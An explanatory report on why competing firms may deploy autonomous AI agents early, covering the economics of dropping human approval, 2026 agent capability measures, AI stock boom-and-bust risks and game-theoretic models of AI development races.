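# Why Competing Firms Build Powerful Autonomous AI, and Why the Value It Creates May Rise and Collapse

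## What is meant by autonomous AI, a boom and a bust

Autonomous AI agents are computer systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person approving each one. Technology companies compete to build them, and investors have put in enough money to move whole stock markets. The bank JP Morgan lists 30 large American companies whose earnings depend heavily on AI. According to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), those companies made up about 26% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in late 2022 and 44% in October 2025. A boom is a period like this one, when prices and investment both rise quickly. A bust is the fast, large loss of value that may follow. Fear of a bust grew in late 2026, when AI shares pulled the index more than 10% below its October high, as Troise and Veiga reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*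 (2026).

This report covers why firms might release agents before anyone understands the risks, even when all of them would do better to go slower, and what happens to the value investors expect from the agents once they have paid for it. Economists, engineers and journalists write about both questions, often using the same words for different things.

### Tools and agents

Suppose a small company receives an invoice for $4,000. Its accounting software reads the invoice, checks it against the order and suggests paying on Thursday. The bookkeeper looks it over and approves the payment. The software here is tool AI, because it answers or advises while a person decides and acts. If the company gives the software access to the bank account and lets it send the money itself, it becomes an agent, even if it reads and checks invoices no better than before. This changes the consequence of an error.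 If the invoice is forged, the bookkeeper has a chance to notice before the money leaves, but the agent may pay it and the next thirty from the same forger before anyone looks.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction between tools and agents in the early 2010s. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage in which he says that both kinds of system start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas an agent's next instruction is "Execute Action A". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks the possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

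Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define an agent as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". Many real arrangements fall between little oversight and none. For example, a company might let its software pay anything under $500 and ask for approval above that. The formal arrangement can also overstate how much oversight there is. If a bookkeeper approves two hundred of the software's suggestions a day without reading them, the software is in practice an agent, even if it is called a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises this as an objection to relying on tools for safety, since people check answers less as they come to trust them.

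Agents already handle money. Bengio and colleagues mention one, Manus, that makes online purchases. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned about increasingly autonomous systems in payments, trading and investment services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, whether the users are customers or the staff of the firm that built it. Developers test their systems first, but Bengio and colleagues judge that these tests predict real-world behaviour poorly. In one experiment they describe, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A developer can therefore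 test a system in good faith and still release it with dangers that nobody knows about.

### What a firm counts and what it leaves out

Economists usually model a firm as self-interested, meaning that it weighs its own gains and losses and ignores everyone else's. This doesn't imply that the firm is malicious or reckless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two AI firms that have reason to fear a disaster only because it would end their own profits. The firms give no weight to the harm it would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms did.

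Harm that a firm leaves out of its accounts is an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people other than the one making the decision. When somebody uses an image generator to make fake intimate pictures of a stranger, the harm to the stranger doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Bengio and colleagues give this as a typical market failure. An externality can also be a benefit, as when a firm releases an agent early and fails in public, and its rivals learn from the failure for free.

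Other losses escape attention because they almost never happen. A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose a company's payment agent earns it $2 million a year but has a 1-in-200 chance each year of making an error that costs $500 million. Economists call this chance the hazard, meaning the probability that the disaster happens in a given year (or month) if it has not happened yet. On average the error costs $2.5 million a year, more than the agent earns. Even so, the company has a 95% chance of going ten years without the error and reporting a steady profit throughout.

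Suppose also that the owners have only $100 million in the company. Under limited liability, owners can lose no more than they put in, so the other $400 million of the loss falls on customers, banks or taxpayers. The error now costs the owners an average of $0.5 million a year, which makes the agent a good bet for them even though it is still a bad one for everyone taken together.

### Price and fundamental value

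The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth on the income that people can reasonably expect from it, discounted for time and risk. Discounting means that a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar today, and a risky dollar for less than a safe one. Imagine a data centre that will bring in $100 million a year for five years, after which its chips are worthless. At a discount rate of 10% a year, its value is

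100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + 100/1.1³ + 100/1.1⁴ + 100/1.1⁵ ≈ $379 million.

If better chips make the data centre obsolete after three years, only the first three terms remain, and the value is $249 million. If investors demand 15% a year instead of 10%, the five-year value drops to $335 million. They might demand more if they decide that the data centre's earnings rise and fall with the whole economy, because they can't avoid this systematic risk by spreading their money across many companies.

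Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price of an asset as P = F + B, where F is fundamental value and B, the remainder, is the bubble. In the standard account, the bubble lasts as long as buyers expect to resell at a higher price. If the data centre sells for $500 million, the bubble seems to be $121 million. But F is an estimate. A buyer who expects $132 million a year would think $500 million a fair price, and nobody can prove that buyer wrong until the years have passed. This is why serious people can look at the same share prices and disagree about whether there is a bubble. In everyday market talk, "bubble" often just means a steep rise in prices.

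### Three kinds of bust

In a repricing, shares fall because investors change their minds about future income or about how much risk they will bear, while the technology goes on working. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a model that cast doubt on the belief that strong AI needs enormous computing power. Shares then fell in many of the companies that had counted on selling that power, although AI itself had got no worse. The Bank of England treats the episode as a natural experiment. A repricing may end a bubble, but it can also happen without one. If chips turn out to last three years instead of five, a fall from $379 million to $249 million is correct. A repricing also doesn't prove that the technology was a fraud. Wang and Chen point out that search, online shopping and cloud computing all became central to the economy, even though many internet companies of the late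 1990s had been worth far less than their share prices.

An overbuilding bust begins with physical capacity and the debt that paid for it, and it can happen even when customers are happy with the product. Suppose the owner of the data centre borrowed $300 million at 8%, to be repaid in equal instalments over five years. An income of $100 million comfortably covers the repayments of about $75 million a year. Then rivals open data centres, half of this one stands idle, and income drops to $50 million. If shareholders had put up all the money, they would now own a disappointing asset, but lenders can force the company into bankruptcy, and their losses may spread to the banks and funds behind them.

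How firms pay for capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power supply) therefore matters as much as how much they spend. Bank of England staff wrote in October 2025 that a fall in prices would not necessarily have severe consequences for the financial system while the AI boom was mainly in shares, which they expected to change. They cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that spending on AI infrastructure would total $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, with $1.5 trillion of it coming from outside the big technology firms' own cash flow. Borrowing has since grown fast. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the hyperscalers, the large technology firms that run the biggest data centres, would more than double their AI-related bond issues in 2026, to over $305 billion.

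Finally, the systems themselves can destroy the value. In July 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made a mistake while installing new code in the program that sent its share orders to market. On 1 August the mistake triggered an old, defective function that could not detect when an order was complete, so the program kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), found that an internal system had emailed staff 97 times about an error before the market opened, and that nobody had acted on the emails. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

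The Knight case gives a fair idea of how fast a firm can lose money when a system acts without approval. It doesn't show how often an AI agent would go wrong, because Knight's program was ordinary software and a person made the installation error. The damage could also spread well beyond one firm. Business Quarter reported that the Bank of England's committee on financial stability has examined what happens when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competitors, whichever was ahead.

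Any of the three can happen without the others. No accident caused the DeepSeek fall, and Knight's loss had nothing to do with overpriced shares or unpaid loans. A builder can go bankrupt with half-empty data centres while AI works well and other AI companies' shares keep their value. One can also trigger another. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes investors selling AI shares in early 2026 because of growing needs for debt and doubts about returns. Worry about overbuilding therefore produced some repricing before any overbuilding bust had occurred. A grave accident could plausibly cause repricing too, but share price movements are not in themselves evidence of whether agents are safe.

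### Where the disagreements lie

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that customers want things done more than they want advice, and will choose agents unless agents are considerably worse. This demand could explain early release even without rivalry between developers. Other writers attribute early release mainly to a race, in which each developer gains by being earlier than its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race towards human-level AI even though reaching it has negative expected value.

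Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about self-interest. They argue that if the danger is great enough, firms may choose pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms have an incentive to deploy too soon, because being first is an advantage, but also an incentive to wait, because they can learn from a rival's experiments.

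People also disagree about how society learns about the risks. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) favour gradual adoption because society can learn about the dangers over time. Others worry that much of this knowledge comes only from use, so holding a technology back also delays learning about its dangers.

Some economists think that prices around a new technology can rise and collapse simply because investors are learning what it is worth. Others blame too much credit, or investors who buy in the hope of reselling at a higher price. Early profits may also be real but give an incomplete picture, because the rare loss that would cancel them has not happened yet. Wang and Chen, writing in May 2026, see a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", meaning that some parts of the AI industry look overpriced and others do not. Bank of England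 staff observe that the valuations of 2025 could instead prove too low if AI transforms the economy as much as some of its builders predict.

People also disagree about whether a bust would make developers more careful. Losses may frighten firms into caution, or leave them short of money and in a greater hurry to sell.

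## The case that profit turns AI tools into autonomous agents

If the small company's invoice software takes two seconds to check an invoice and the bookkeeper takes another 58 to approve the payment, making the software ten times faster still leaves the company handling about one invoice a minute. Removing the approval step lets it handle thirty. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern, starts from this kind of arithmetic, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If approval takes a fraction h of a task's total time, speeding up the other steps can make the task at most 1/h times faster. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, speeding up the rest of the process can at most double the program's speed.

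The bookkeeper's one-minute check also takes up a larger share of the total time as the software gets faster. Dropping the check saves less than 2% of the time when the software takes an hour per invoice, but nearly all of it when the software takes two seconds. Firms therefore gain more by turning tools into agents as the tools improve, and Gwern thinks they may accept an agent that is worse in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

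Keeping a person involved might still be worth the delay if they catch mistakes. Gwern answers with the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to look for tactical errors. Later, players left most of the game to the programs and picked among their suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and today people mostly help by preparing openings. Chess suits this argument unusually well because the rules determine who won and a program can play an unlimited number of practice games. In other work, a person may have information that the software lacks, such as a bookkeeper who knows that a supplier has just changed banks.

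### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and computations learns more from the same effort. For example, a program might need to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a machine part fails. If somebody else picks the test temperatures at random, the program needs about 1,000 tests to get within about one degree. If the program picks them itself, it can start at 500, go to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, which gets it that close in ten tests. In general, for an error of size ε, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Few real problems are this simple, but the same principle applies when a system decides which examples to study or how long to work on a hard question.

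AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games and reached professional strength. It then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern's explanation is that human records leave out moves no competent player would make, so a program that learns only from them can fail badly in the positions those moves create. He also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools, since an agent can always behave like a tool by answering and doing nothing else. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a buyer would want to know whether that is true of a new product.

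Learning by acting explains why developers will train systems to act, but it doesn't by itself explain why a customer would stop approving payments. A developer can let a system act freely during training and then sell it as an adviser, just as AlphaGo could have suggested moves to a person after learning by self-play. To explain why customers would stop, Gwern also needs the argument about speed, which is that delay puts customers at a disadvantage and that they must compete with others who have already stopped approving payments.

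Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made a stronger claim. He wrote that once human-level agents are possible, they will be able to beat the combinations of people and tools available at the time in every important competition, including competitions for money, power and knowledge. Because the claim is about human-level agents, it leaves open how a firm would do with agents that are excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Kokotajlo also noted that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that agents would not be powerful enough, compared with other systems, to give developers a strong incentive to build them.

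### Tool World and Agent World

How much could autonomy be worth to a whole economy? Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them and produce more agents. Leaving out some detail, output in the model is

Y = K^0.35 × [A(L + ωN)]^0.65,

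where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of agents and ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace. In Tool World, N is zero.

Technology improves when researchers have ideas, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the population still limits how many researchers there are. In Agent World, agents do research as well. Their number depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought, so as output rises, the economy can buy hardware for more agents, which raise output further. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also lets firms run more agents on the same hardware.

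Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. Nobody knows the most important numbers, so he drew them from wide ranges. One agent could do the work of one to ten ordinary workers or one to twenty researchers, and society could spend 0.3% to 10% of its output on computing hardware.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
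| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Average growth is 3.8 percentage points a year higher in Agent World than in Tool World. By 2045 the Agent World economy is on average 3.55 times as large, which Sytsma in places rounds to three. A few simulations with explosive growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates in the table, 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, the Agent World economy would be only about 1.65 times as large. That would still be an extraordinary gain from a single policy choice, but much smaller than the "three times larger" Sytsma describes.

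The direction of the result follows from the model's assumptions. As Sytsma acknowledges, Tool World grows slowly because the model ties it to the human population, while Agent World has no such limit. He also assumes that displaced workers move smoothly to other jobs and that agents are perfect substitutes for workers, although studies of current AI more often find that it complements them. Even so, Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of the simulations, where agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

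Simulated economies where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little, while those where agents made up more than 90% grew rapidly. Sytsma takes this as a sign that cautious, partial adoption might capture only a fraction of the benefit. But the low-share simulations are mostly ones where agents were weak or expensive to run, so they don't show how much a country would lose by limiting its use of good agents.

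### If the agents are not safe

All these gains depend on the assumption that developers have solved safety and alignment, so that agents do what people want and cause no large-scale harm. Sytsma says explicitly that nobody has shown this to be possible. He therefore calculates that, to make up for its slower growth, Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the output of 2025, depending on how much society dislikes risk. This is surprisingly little beside an economy three times larger, mainly because most of the extra growth comes late and he discounts the future at 8% a year.

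His figures allow a rough calculation of how much danger would cancel the gain. For a planner who values output by its logarithm (so that each doubling is worth the same), Tool World would need 21% more output to match Agent World. Now suppose that agents may cause a disaster that destroys 90% of the value of Agent World's output. The planner is indifferent between the two worlds when the probability p of the disaster satisfies

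ln(1.21) = p × ln(10), which gives p ≈ 8%.

That is a risk of about 0.4% a year if spread evenly over twenty years. If the disaster would destroy 99% of the value, a probability of 4% is enough. If it would destroy everything, this planner accepts no risk.

Dropping the safety assumption changes a firm's calculation less than society's, and how much it changes depends on who suffers the harm. Imagine an agent that saves its buyer $100,000 a year but has a 12% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage. If the buyer bears the damage, the expected loss is $120,000 a year, and no buyer who knows the odds will want the agent at any price. The developer then has a good commercial reason to make it safer. If the damage falls on strangers who cannot recover their losses, the agent is still worth $100,000 a year to the buyer. A buyer who bears the damage but doesn't know about the risk will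 also value it at $100,000. The agent can therefore be a net loss for society while the developer's incentive to sell it barely changes.

Delay also looks expensive. Sytsma estimates that if agents became able to multiply themselves a month earlier, the gain would be worth about 5% of a year's output, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. He warns that the estimate doesn't account for how haste might undermine the safety work on which the gain depends. The gain would also be spread across the whole economy, so a developer would receive only part of it, though competition may make developers feel an urgent need to secure even that part.

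### What autonomy earns in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete alone half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original plot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that AI was still improving exponentially on work whose results can be checked automatically.

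The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

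Results on real work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Performance also varied a good deal by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which is the running of finished models.

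A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody will check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates how long a task can be if AI must succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam, a technology writer, calculated that this was 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times when he compared benchmark and real-work results for the same models. These gaps are still very large, but he had to infer the benchmark horizons from a more general index of AI ability, and some of the tasks that staff delegated may have been impossible.

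People who use agents seem to value them highly. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. That would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But these figures don't measure what outside customers have paid, since OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices and the survey question was hypothetical. They also don't show whether AI firms can keep this value as income.

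METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence of a business gain. METR estimated that the models of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. If agents can help a developer improve its product nearly twice as fast, it has a reason to use them. But METR had no controlled comparison, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

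In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI can evidently write most of the code and be very valuable while people still direct most of the work.

### When a reliable tool is worth more

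This pattern fits the view of Eric Drexler. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the main opposing work that Gwern lists, argued that AI systems for narrow domains would win economically despite the benefits of agency. The invoice company might buy separate systems to read invoices, spot forgeries and forecast cash, and the bookkeeper would decide what to do with the results. According to Sytsma, the physicist Max Tegmark makes a related argument about safety, that controllable tools could bring great advances in areas such as health care without the dangers of general autonomous systems.

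Approval has a price, and so does an error that nobody catches. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, a check costs k, redoing a failed task costs r, and a failure that slips through costs D. If checks catch every failure, dropping them pays only when

(1 − p) × (D − r) < k.

Suppose a three-hour task costs $300 in a person's time, while an agent costs $40 to run and its work costs $50 to check. With the 46% success rate from OpenAI, using the agent, checking its work and having a person redo the failures costs $252 on average, which is less than having a person do the task from the start. Skipping the check saves money only if an uncaught failure costs less than about $393, which is $93 more than redoing the task. That limit rises to $1,300 at 95% success and $5,300 at 99%. A firm could therefore use agents heavily for years and still have good reason to require approval for almost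 everything they do. If checking costs $100, using the 46% agent costs $302 on average, and a person might as well do the task.

In October, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, which a computer can check easily, and software tests do the same for code. Checking is much harder when success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Newer models do better, but METR still rates them only "borderline above the bar".

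Gwern could accept all of this, since he expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. The disagreement is about how long agents will stay considerably worse, and in how many kinds of work.

### How much work will go ahead without approval

Gwern's argument implies that the share will keep rising as agents improve. He thinks regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change in some places, but that the pressure will remain. He gives no percentage or date. Kokotajlo's claim implies that people will approve very little in the most competitive fields once agents reach human level. Sytsma chose his two worlds as extremes and expects a gradual shift, with some sectors largely automated by 2045 and others still using AI as an assistant.

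On Drexler's view, the share of work AI does without human approval could stay low even if AI does most of the work, because people would keep combining specialised systems and making the decisions. Checking takes time and money, which suggests an outcome between the two views. Firms will probably drop approval quickly where a computer can test the result or mistakes do little harm, and slowly where mistakes do serious harm or are hard to see. The two sides therefore differ most clearly over work that depends on judgment. If agents start doing that work without approval, and their users do better than competitors who still check, the economic case for tools will be hard to defend.

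By Google's figure, about 12% of code changes needed no human steering or contribution, although a person may have approved some of them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but "led" meant doing most of a task under human supervision. In one case that The Rundown AI describes, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The work done without approval made up nearly all the hours spent on the job, but a person still made the decision to deploy the repair.

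## The case that rivalry makes early deployment rational for each firm and harmful to all

Customer demand explains why a developer would sell agents, but not why it would sell them before it understood the risks. A developer with no rivals could spend another year on testing and lose only a year's income, while one with rivals might lose the market. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

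Suppose each of two firms earns $3 billion if both take their time and $1 billion if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns $4 billion and the other earns nothing. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns $1 billion more by rushing, so both rush and each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had taken their time. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies it as a central assumption of people who favour racing, and disputes it. Whether AI firms face such a dilemma depends on what they gain by being first, what they lose in a disaster and what their rivals do.

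### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

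The simplest case has n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Finishing first instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

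s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each one is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what would happen if it did.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
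|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, so at μ = 10 differences in skill can matter ten times as much as recklessness, which makes every case safer. Knowledge of rivals' capabilities increases the danger because a team that can see a close rival has a reason to cut corners. If all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only the precautions it can without losing its lead.

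Adding teams usually increases the danger, but at μ = 10 it reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. Trust can help a great deal, since halving the enmity between five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% at μ = 2.

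The finding about knowledge is less robust because it comes from a race in which the highest score always wins, while real research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a weaker competitor win sometimes. They found that making capabilities public is then safer than keeping them private, unless small leads are nearly decisive. Competitors who discover they are close still cut corners, but those who discover they are far apart compete less. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

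### What happens when more firms join

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

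In a simplified model, a firm has more reason to move money from safety to speed when it has more rivals. Suppose an industry spends $50 billion on speed, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that spending. If one of two equal firms moves $1 billion from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point. With ten equal firms, the same move raises it by about 1.8 points. The firm's own safety work also matters less to it, because its chance of building AGI first is only 10%, down from 50% with two firms.

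The danger can grow until even the winner should expect to lose by building AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens above a critical market size, and that firms still race. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it safely, doom costs every firm $200 billion, and with five firms racing the risk of doom has reached 40%. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −$20 billion. A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning expects −$68 billion if it races, and −$80 billion if it drops out while the other four continue at the same risk. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

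Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached a different conclusion about numbers. In that model, each player decides how loosely to restrain its technology, which for AI means how much a system may do independently. Looser restraints make the technology stronger in the competition. They also raise the chance of crossing an unknown threshold beyond which everyone suffers a catastrophe. Only the loosest player's choice matters for the danger. If N is the number of players, w the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α how strongly the competition rewards power, the temptation to loosen restraints a little is proportional to

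αw(N − 1) / [N(N + w)].

When the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe (w below 1), this is largest with two players. If w = 0.1, it is about a third lower with five players than with two, and more than 60% lower with ten, because one player's small gain in power is less likely to change the result when there are more players.

The models differ in what a new entrant brings. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources, so ten firms share what two had, and a given sum buys each of them relatively more. In Polborn's model, each player brings its own full-strength technology. This difference complicates policy, because merging five firms into two would reduce the danger if entrants mostly split existing staff and chips, but could increase it if each of the five had its own. A single developer is still the safest case in Polborn's model.

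Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive several remedies besides consolidation. A firm that can credibly commit to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too, and a government project that puts safety first could have the same effect. Regulating resources can help in some markets, but in others, especially those with few firms, more resources make firms safer. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, since common limits relieve the pressure to keep up. Firms that spend billions on speed may therefore be sincere when they publicly call for regulation.

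### When the cost of disaster cancels out

One might expect a big enough disaster to frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if everyone suffers the disaster equally. Two players can each deploy an AI worth V at a cost of I. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each of them D. The player who deploys first, the leader, keeps a share 1 − S of the value, and the follower gets S. Their expected payoffs are

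Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player is indifferent between leading and following when these are equal. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels, which leaves

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Above this value each player would rather lead, however large D is. Deployment is profitable in its own right, however, only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

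V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region", where a player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. The region exists whenever D is greater than SI / [(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. (This condition follows from the two thresholds, but Tan's proof prints a different one.) If the winner takes everything (S = 0), the region exists for any disaster cost above zero.

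In one example, an AI worth $30 billion costs $10 billion to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses $100 billion. The leader expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −$6 billion and the follower expects −$20 billion, so both want to lead. If a disaster would instead cost each player $1 trillion, the leader expects −$186 billion and the follower −$200 billion, so leading is still better by $14 billion. But the AI would now have to be worth $262.5 billion, up from $37.5 billion, to justify the risks of deployment. A worse disaster therefore widens the suicide region. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that holds back can expect to survive, so the destruction a war would cause deters it from striking.

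The size of the disaster cancels out only if a player expects its rival to deploy now anyway. Tan compares leading now with following now, which assumes that somebody deploys now. The size of the disaster matters a great deal when the choice is between deploying now and both players waiting. In the model, the probability of safety rises with research time. If both players waited until it reached 90%, the same $30 billion AI would earn the leader an expected $7 billion, and the follower's expected loss would halve to $10 billion.

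Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan answers that the players in that model are still deciding whether to race, whereas AI developers are already racing and expect their rivals to speed up. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks fit either description. Both men would like their firms to wait together, but Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce a joint delay.

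Mistrust of a rival's competence strengthens the incentive to deploy first. If a player believes that its own AI would be safer, leading has an extra benefit of D × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the $100 billion example, suppose a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. The premium is then $10 billion, which covers the cost of deployment, so the player would rather lead as long as the AI were worth anything. Both players can believe that their own AI is the safer one. The disaster cost no longer cancels out in this case, and it gives players a reason to hurry, which is strongest for those who fear disaster most.

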